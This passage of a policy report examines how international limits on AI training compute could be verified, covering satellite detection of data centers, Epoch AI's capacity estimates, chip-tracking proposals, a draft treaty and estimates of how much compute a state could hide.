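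The stakes were also unequal. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so it risked less by accepting a ban it had no way to check than it would have by accepting unverified limits on Soviet nuclear missiles. A state might therefore verify an agreement closely because cheating would be dangerous, and the same danger might make cheating more tempting.

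Comparing the agreements of 1972 controls for some of this. The same two governments negotiated them in the same period, and the same American satellites passed over the silos and the germ laboratories. The Soviet Union broadly kept the limits on silos but built an enormous illegal biological industry. The biggest difference was how visible the limited activity was. Adding the ABM Treaty's article on NTM to the Biological Weapons Convention would probably not have changed Soviet behavior, because the satellites it protected could not see inside a fermenter. An AI agreement that relied on satellites to check something they cannot see would in practice be unverified, even if its text provided for monitoring.

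## Tests of how well satellites find AI data centers

In an AI data center, as in a Soviet germ laboratory, the activity that an agreement would limit takes place indoors. But a large AI data center uses as much electricity as a city, and almost all of it turns into heat. The equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat usually stands outside, where satellites can photograph it. Since 2025, several researchers have tested how much they can learn from such photographs.

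### What shows from above

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a public database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation as the three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how sharp an image must be to show these features. Analysts measure sharpness by the width of ground one pixel covers.

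| Sign | Appearance | Pixel size needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Cleared land, then foundations, steel and a roof | 10 meters for the outline | Early stages look like any large building |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and metal frames | 50 centimeters | Often indoors in China and the Gulf; may serve a neighbor |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 centimeters | Resemble chillers if the image is too blurry to show fans |
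| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few very large fans | 50 centimeters | Other cooling equipment can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 centimeters or less | Some sites have no visible cooling equipment |
| Heat | Warm roofs and machinery in thermal images | Probably 3.5 meters | Many other industrial sites are warm |

The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free and frequent images with 10-meter pixels, so anyone can follow a large construction project. Recent sharp images cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, and clouds can delay them. Delays matter because companies build these sites quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, including projections. American satellites took about two years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar. With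 a similar delay, they would find the fastest data center projects only after they had reached one gigawatt.

Photographs can sometimes show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a picture of a Meta site in Utah in which colored smears on many of the cooling fans indicate that they were turning. Thermal images could provide more direct evidence. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite with 3.5-meter thermal pixels. One of its executives told Payload, a space industry publication, that such images give a sense of what is happening "underneath the structure." SatVu sells these images, though, and the Federation of American Scientists expects them to be useful for data centers but has not tested them.

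Air pollution is another clue when a site burns its own gas. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure emissions from the power plant that supplies Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI. The plant is about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. Its emissions rose over time to far above the levels its permit implied. This method cannot identify individual buildings, because each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, and it does not help find sites that take clean power from the grid.

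Satellite images of a finished data center do not show what kind of chips are inside, how many there are or what they are computing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of equipment the builders planned. Those pictures would still not distinguish a site used to train a banned model from one used to answer customers' questions.

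### How Epoch AI finds its sites

Epoch AI began its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, or about 15 percent by its estimate. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 percent by September 2026, with 86 sites. By December 3 it was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database now lists 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts.

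The researchers usually start with company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts. They seldom find a site by looking through images of unfamiliar places. For example, they learned from a New York Times article that Amazon was building in Mississippi. In images of Madison County, they then found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found some sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta project in Ohio, they noticed data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft nearby.

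Local paperwork is just as important. In the United States, diesel generators need air-quality permits, which often list the number of generators and each one's capacity. Applications for gas turbines may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. When images do not reveal the location, the researchers use AI tools to search documents for an address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that not all construction records are public, because state and local laws vary.

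Most of the sites are in the United States, where these records are easiest to get. Epoch AI has also analyzed a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, using images, company disclosures and information about Chinese chips. The method can therefore work in a more secretive country, although Huawei was not hiding this data center.

The 46 percent is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI deliberately concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the remaining 54 percent is computing capacity that it never looked for. The share is also weak evidence of how well satellites would do alone. Under an AI agreement, a government that wanted to cheat could keep its project out of the news and the permit files, and monitors would have to rely mostly on satellite images.

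### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI's estimate of a site's computing capacity usually begins with its cooling equipment. The researchers identify the type, count the units and fans, and measure them. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the heat that each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

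Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. If a site has 100 megawatts of IT power, each chip draws 700 watts, and servers and networks raise the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74, the site can power about 82,000 chips.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, compared with about 212 implied by the water flow listed in a permit. Where the researchers had another estimate of IT power, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model to fit those same cases. Manufacturers' specifications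 suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. By the researchers' own analysis, 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

An error of that size would make a precise limit hard to enforce. If an agreement capped sites at 100 megawatts and the estimate for one site was 120, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 86 to 168.

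Much larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once estimated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin had a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. For now, this innocent building practice hides the most useful visible sign, and a concealment rule like the one in the 1972 agreements would allow it.

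Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power adds an uncertainty that better photographs would not remove. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Meta's site in Utah has 133 megawatts and 151,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,140 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Horinger's chips were as efficient as Meta's would estimate its capacity at about 193,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. This mistake would resemble the American overestimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

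Images also show a site's capacity rather than how much of it is used. Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' study compared images of two sites with what companies and officials had said about them. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check on that database.

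Khazna planned its Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates as 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. On October 15, 2024, the company announced that construction had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the site's outline and disturbed ground inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August.

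The images also cast doubt on Khazna's schedule. The company had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in November builders were still working on the roof. By then Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The only ambiguity was whether "steel structures" meant the frame or something else.

An earlier picture of Ajman, from May 2024, is more relevant to finding a hidden site. Five months before the announcement, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. The analyst recognized them as the start of a data center because later events had shown what Khazna was building there.

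At Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis, images worked well alongside public records. The images showed three substations. The local utility had said that one would supply 8 megawatts and another 150. The third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which matched the utility's plan to deliver another 150 megawatts. Epoch AI's model of the cooling equipment was less precise, giving a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which included the published figure of 300.

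Images also helped correct a violation at Colossus. In 2024 xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, within the 15 that local authorities had since approved. As at Krasnoyarsk, the rule concerned something visible. But the photographs that showed 35 turbines came from an airplane hired for the purpose, and a country that was hiding a data center would probably not let a hired airplane fly over it.

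### How much the images leave out

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had earlier published a study of the world's data centers, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main point was that analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, the type of chips or the power consumption from images. The federation argues in its own study that analysts can still use images to verify construction, confirm that visible equipment is there and roughly estimate capacity.

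Epoch AI's results have weakened the objection about power. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 50-megawatt site from a 500-megawatt one, so it is good enough to check a limit on very large data centers. Heim and Pilz are still right about chips. Epoch AI infers the type of chip mainly from sales and ownership records, and Horinger shows how much depends on that inference.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because the federation accepts in its study that images cannot show chips. It adds that images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since even a very large hall may look too generic to recognize. It also describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, which was too pessimistic because Joshua Clymer had published a working classifier in 2025.

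### The ten-megawatt threshold

Clymer's classifier sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, so the result has led to a rule of thumb that satellites can find sites of that size.

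The evidence for the rule is weak. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the result doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts, but this means little because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many they tested. If there were 20, a classifier that misses 14 percent of such sites would still have a 5 percent chance of finding them all. If there were 100, the same would be true of a classifier that misses 3 percent. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier could find every large data center by labeling every large building as one.

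Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the 10,000-chip figure is based on a single analysis. They support it with a separate argument about cooling equipment, which changes with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks | Satellite detection of an undisguised site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large outdoor plant | Very unusual | Reliable |
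| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small units on a 12-meter container | Similar to ordinary air conditioning | Practically none |

The argument that satellites could find a site with 10,000 chips is that it would need a lot of cooling for a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 chips uses the kind of cooling equipment that many mid-size buildings have on their roofs. The equipment for 100 chips is hard to distinguish from the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

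Searching for smaller sites also means checking more places. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They thought the count of large sites was probably too low because it omitted many corporate and Chinese facilities. Both estimates include all kinds of data centers, most of which were not built for AI.

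Other evidence weakens in a similar way. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have steady loads too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. These mines are also full of hot computers, so an analyst could easily mistake one for an AI site in a thermal image.

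If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, an agreement would have to cover smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect satellite detection to fail before controls on known data centers do. Satellites that could monitor a limit when governments signed an agreement might be unable to monitor it a few years later.

### Searching a million buildings

Even a classifier that finds every large data center could be hard to use if it also raises many false alarms. Suppose a country or region has 1,000 large data centers and a million other large buildings. If the classifier flags all 1,000 data centers and 1 percent of the other buildings, it produces 11,000 alarms, and only about 9 percent of them are real.

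A false-alarm rate of 1 percent may be optimistic. If the classifier relied only on the presence of a cooling tower, it would wrongly flag about 3 percent of smaller buildings, based on the American figures. The true rate could be much lower, because the tall arrays at a 10-megawatt data center look different from the small units on most roofs.

A second check, such as a thermal image, would help. If it confirmed 90 percent of the real sites and only 5 percent of the false alarms, it would leave 900 real sites and 500 other buildings, so 64 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. But a cryptocurrency mine would probably pass both checks, so the true share could be lower.

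The search would be harder under an agreement, because governments would declare most of their sites. Suppose they declared 990 of the 1,000 and hid 10. After analysts removed the declared sites from the list, the classifier would give 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. The second check would reduce these to 9 true alarms and 500 false ones. At the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed each side, inspectors would need about 28 years to visit all 509 sites.

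Tracking buildings from the start of construction would reduce false alarms further. Suppose 20,000 of the million buildings were new and all the hidden sites were among them. The classifier would raise 200 false alarms, and the second check would cut these to 10, leaving 19 alarms in total, 9 of them real. Inspectors could visit nearly all of those sites within a year. Analysts used satellites to monitor missile silos in much the same way in the 1970s, looking for new digging rather than identifying everything already on the ground. The method would miss chips that a government installed in an old factory.

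These numbers are invented, but they show why satellites and inspectors would depend on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly judges that visual and infrared images would help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

### Sites that somebody is hiding

None of these tests measured how well satellites find a data center that a state is trying to hide. Companies announced many of the sites in Epoch AI's database, and Khazna publicized Ajman in press releases. Clymer could test the classifier only on data centers that somebody had already found, which are likely the more conspicuous ones.

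A state trying to hide a site could put the cooling equipment indoors, generate its own power or use an existing industrial building. Researchers have so far analyzed such methods on paper. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) does so for sites on the seabed. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites and other methods together could still miss a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they call this question under-investigated. Intelligence agencies may have better sensors and methods than the public research reflects.

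In a fair test, one team would disguise a data center, or realistic images of one, and another would search a large area without knowing whether anything was there. The test would count both misses and false alarms, and record how long the search took. Until someone publishes such a test, detection rates for openly built data centers are best treated as upper limits on what the same methods would achieve against a state hiding one.

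## Proposals for verifying AI agreements and estimates of what could stay hidden

Most researchers who have designed verification systems for AI agreements give satellites a small role. They doubt that images would reveal every hidden data center, and images of a declared one would not show what its chips were doing. How much these gaps matter depends on what an agreement prohibits.

### What monitors would have to observe

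| Rule | What satellites alone could establish | What else monitors would need |
|---|---|---|
| No new large data centers | Whether anyone is openly building one above roughly 10 megawatts | Visits to ambiguous or converted buildings |
| A cap on total computing capacity | The approximate power of known large sites | Chip sales records, serial numbers and counts inside buildings |
| No training run above a set size | Almost nothing, unless no site is large enough | Inspectors or monitoring devices at declared sites, and a way to find hidden chips |
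| Limits on how declared chips are used | Whether a site is running | Records of what the chips computed, and a way to check them |

A ban on new data centers is the closest equivalent to the SALT I limit on missile silos, because construction is visible to satellites. But it would limit buildings rather than computing power. An owner who replaced chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site with chips as efficient as those at Meta's site in Utah would more than double the site's computing capacity, and the cooling equipment outside could stay the same.

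A cap on total capacity would cover those upgrades, but satellites could not count the new chips. Sales records are more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI showing that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect further work to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors would not know where each traced chip is, but they would know which company to ask.

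Negotiators would probably express a limit on training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By their figures, a data center with 100,000 H100 chips could reach it in under three hours. If the data center normally ran models to answer customers' questions, satellites could not distinguish those hours of training from its usual work.

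Rules about use are even harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of requiring developers to test, before they release a new model widely, whether it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Monitors would have to know which model, data and code the chips had run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that knowing only totals, such as the FLOP used in training, would probably not be enough. It also predicts that what the United States and China can verify will largely determine which rules they negotiate over. If they had only satellites, they would probably choose to limit construction, which would leave them free to train dangerous models in existing buildings.

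### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), an early survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by how much they depend on the country under suspicion. Satellites, power monitoring and financial intelligence need little cooperation. Inspections of data centers and chip factories need the country's consent, and tracking chips requires rules about the hardware.

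Later designs rely more on methods that need cooperation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than trying to detect secret data centers. They doubt that monitors could reliably find a covert site, and they expect that developers will increasingly be able to train one model across many inconspicuous sites. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would limit, and few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print their finest features. However, China is developing its own supply chain, so foreign monitors would need access there too.

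The simplest way to track chips is to send inspectors to count them and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. Later, chips might respond to signals from servers in known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. But if the owner extracted the chip's secret digital key, another device could respond in its place.

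Tracking also has to cover what the chips do. One proposal would connect small groups of chips closely but allow very little data to pass between groups. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, text answers to customers would fit easily, but a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day to send. Ordinary training requires many thousands of updates. Newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often, so a limit like this might slow a forbidden run rather than prevent it.

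In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

1. security features inside the chips
2. devices that record data passing between chips
3. sensors, such as power meters, that check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
4. programs to protect and reward whistleblowers
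5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence, including spies and intercepted communications

Satellite images are not one of the layers. Baker and colleagues list them, with public information, as a less robust supplement.

The devices in the second and third layers would let monitors repeat a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. As with warhead inspections under New START, a small random sample can be enough. If a site declares a million jobs and falsifies 1,000 of them, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one false job. This method cannot detect work that the owner never declares, which is why the power meters are necessary. Nobody has yet built the full system, and the authors expect that states could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. The three layers that depend on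 people could start sooner, but their effectiveness would depend on the loyalty of everyone involved in a violation.

Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published another broad design, *Verification for International AI Governance*, in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten find 17 types of measure in it. Nine apply to sites already under control, and only three (satellites, aircraft and power monitoring) are physical ways to look for hidden sites. They compare eight proposals and conclude that researchers have paid less attention to finding hidden chips than to monitoring known ones.

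### A draft treaty with the ABM Treaty's wording

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a full draft treaty. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²². Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would register these groups within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

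Article X of the draft copies the 1972 rules on national technical means (NTM) almost word for word, including the bans on interference and deliberate concealment. But it omits the exemption for existing construction practices, which would have protected those Amazon data centers that have no visible cooling fans. Under the draft, a dispute about such a building would depend on whether the owner meant to conceal anything, which is very hard to judge from a photograph.

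The draft combines NTM with much closer monitoring. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites, and chip factories would have to stop production if nobody could track their chips. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and aircraft as very useful for checking on another country's groups of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, but give them no role at 100. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful for groups as small as 16.

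The provision for challenge inspections has a serious weakness because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year, but each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be those two countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives an accused state no right to refuse. A veto would at least be a warning sign, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation.

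The draft also allows less physical access at sites that matter for national security. This makes the draft easier to accept, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give, but a military data center is also a likely place for a government to cheat.

| Design | Main approach | Role of satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A survey of ten methods | One of several that need little cooperation |
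| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips, by inspection at first | Secondary |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers of devices and human sources | Supplement |
| Harack and colleagues | A broad mix, mostly for declared sites | One of three physical ways to search for hidden sites |
| Scher and colleagues | Moving chips into monitored sites | Finding large undeclared sites |

### The Plan A estimate

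*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed public estimate of how much a state could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this path Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, both countries would control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that the other side could audit.

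The forecasters are 80 percent confident that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.75 percent of the 200 million projected in the scenario for the start of 2029. They assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

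With chips as efficient as those at Meta's Utah site, even this small share would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power, more than six times the average for the sites in Epoch AI's database. By 2029, more efficient chips would reduce the power needed, and a state could spread them over many sites. The estimate covers only what China could acquire by the start of the deal, and the forecasters think the United States would probably discover a project of this size after that.

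The result depends mostly on chip records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the largest data centers are hard to hide and that investigators could trace other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. It concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were monitored. That does not follow, because the estimate is a share of the world's capacity, of which China has only a small part.

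Epoch AI counts smuggling allegations covering almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of what China had legally imported or made. Including these, China would have about 1.5 million, or roughly 7 percent of the 20.2 million worldwide. If China had the same share when the deal began, the median estimate would equal about a tenth of its chips, and the top of the range nearly a fifth.

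The smuggling figures also make the estimate look plausible. If the 300,000 allegedly diverted chips all reached China and still worked in 2029, they would be 0.15 percent of the capacity in the scenario, which is above the bottom of the range. China would need about five times that capacity to reach the median. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true amount of smuggling is higher, although courts have not tested most of the allegations.

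There is more disagreement about how dangerous the hidden chips would be. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters think a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because progress depends heavily on computing power and the project would have little of it. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a project with 0.75 percent of the world's capacity could match, after about four and a half years, what all the world's chips could have done at the start of the deal.

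A secret project would probably not improve that quickly by itself, because finding better algorithms also takes many chips for experiments. But it could use other people's discoveries. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. The forecasters reply that Plan A includes measures to slow such discoveries. Lawful capacity would also keep growing, so the hidden chips would become a smaller share of the total.

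This growth is risky because, if the deal collapsed, either country could quickly redirect a huge stock of lawful chips to the race that the agreement had stopped. Monitoring would reveal this at once but could not prevent it. The forecasters also acknowledge their uncertainty, and members of their team had differing intuitions about secret projects. Because the 0.1 to 1.4 percent range assumes competent American policy, it is best read as what an ambitious program of inspection and chip tracking might achieve, and satellites alone would do worse.

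### How fast a violation could pay off

Under the ABM Treaty, American satellites missed the Krasnoyarsk radar for about two years but still found it years before it could operate. A hidden data center, by contrast, might break a limit on training within days of being switched on. Scher and colleagues calculate how long different numbers of chips would take to reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one other proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and two more set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to all three limits.

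| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites might be useful even after a hidden site began running. A site with 10,000 chips would need three years to break the limit, leaving time to detect it and send inspectors. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors would have to find the same site during construction. The lower limit is more cautious about model capabilities, since DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025, took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The higher limit would also have to come down as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²⁵ after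 three years.

The draft treaty's timetable for finding existing chips follows the same logic. States would begin monitoring groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest groups could take two years, although the treaty text sets a deadline of 120 days for all groups. Each deadline is about as long as a group of that size would need to finish a forbidden training run. But the calculation treats each group separately. Ten hidden groups of 1,000 chips each could train one model together in little more than a day, if they could exchange data fast enough.

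A country could exceed a limit without gaining an advantage. A single run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model weaker than many that already exist, so the violation would not be militarily significant. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade concerns a decisive advantage, while Gan's model of a pause, with a rival six months behind, begins with a period of 12 months. These figures measure different things under different assumptions, but they shrink as algorithms improve. An agreement signed after AI systems had automated much of AI research would leave less time to catch a violation than one signed earlier.

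### Arguments about the nuclear comparison

Supporters of AI agreements often cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its inspectors routinely work in commercial plants, as inspectors of data centers would. AI chips also resemble enriched uranium because they are expensive, specialized and hard to make in secret. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, similarly argues that computing power is one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI requires it.

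The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for quantities. Nuclear inspectors can use nearly the same thresholds for decades because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall threefold each year. An AI agreement would have to tighten its limits repeatedly or restrict research, and Scher and colleagues propose both. They would prohibit some work on more efficient algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Satellites could not detect violations of this rule, which might take only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

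Mark Daley discusses the conflict between assurance and secrecy in *Proving the Negative*. A monitor who can prove that a chip is not training a forbidden model may also learn how a permitted one works. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem and limited what inspectors could measure. The scanner at Votkinsk, for example, examined only a missile's second stage. Engineers could try to do the same for AI with sealed devices that report only whether a rule has been broken. But both sides would have to trust those devices, and a stolen model can be copied at almost no cost.

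Ankit Panda and James McKeon put more weight on politics and definitions. The draft treaty leaves the exact definition of "AI chips" to an annex that nobody has written. Negotiators would also have to distinguish training from running a finished model, although the same chips do both. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to define a "heavy" missile, and a dispute over the SS-19 followed. An AI agreement would probably produce more such disputes, because companies redesign chips and training methods far faster than states replaced missiles. Better monitoring would not settle them.

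Politics could help an agreement as well as hinder it. Baker and colleagues argue that a frightening event can bring rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a shared fear of superintelligence would also reduce the temptation to cheat. Each government would still need some way to know that the other shared that fear.

### What governments have agreed

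No international agreement limits how much computing power a country may use to train AI. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits and created no inspections. A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check compliance. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is legally binding, but it relies on members' own reports and excludes national defense.

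The closest thing to a working system of chip control is the United States' unilateral restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China and other countries. The smuggling figures show how many chips can get past such controls when the receiving countries don't cooperate. The United Nations brief discusses tracking chips and modifying their design, but its advice is not binding.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty. They propose starting with voluntary measures, such as disclosing the number of large data centers, and adding verified limits later. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in under two years, while estimates for chips secure enough to resist a capable state run from two to five years. If governments signed an agreement before this technology was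 ready, they would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence. If they also refused to admit inspectors, they would have roughly the means the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1972, plus better cameras and chipmakers' sales records.
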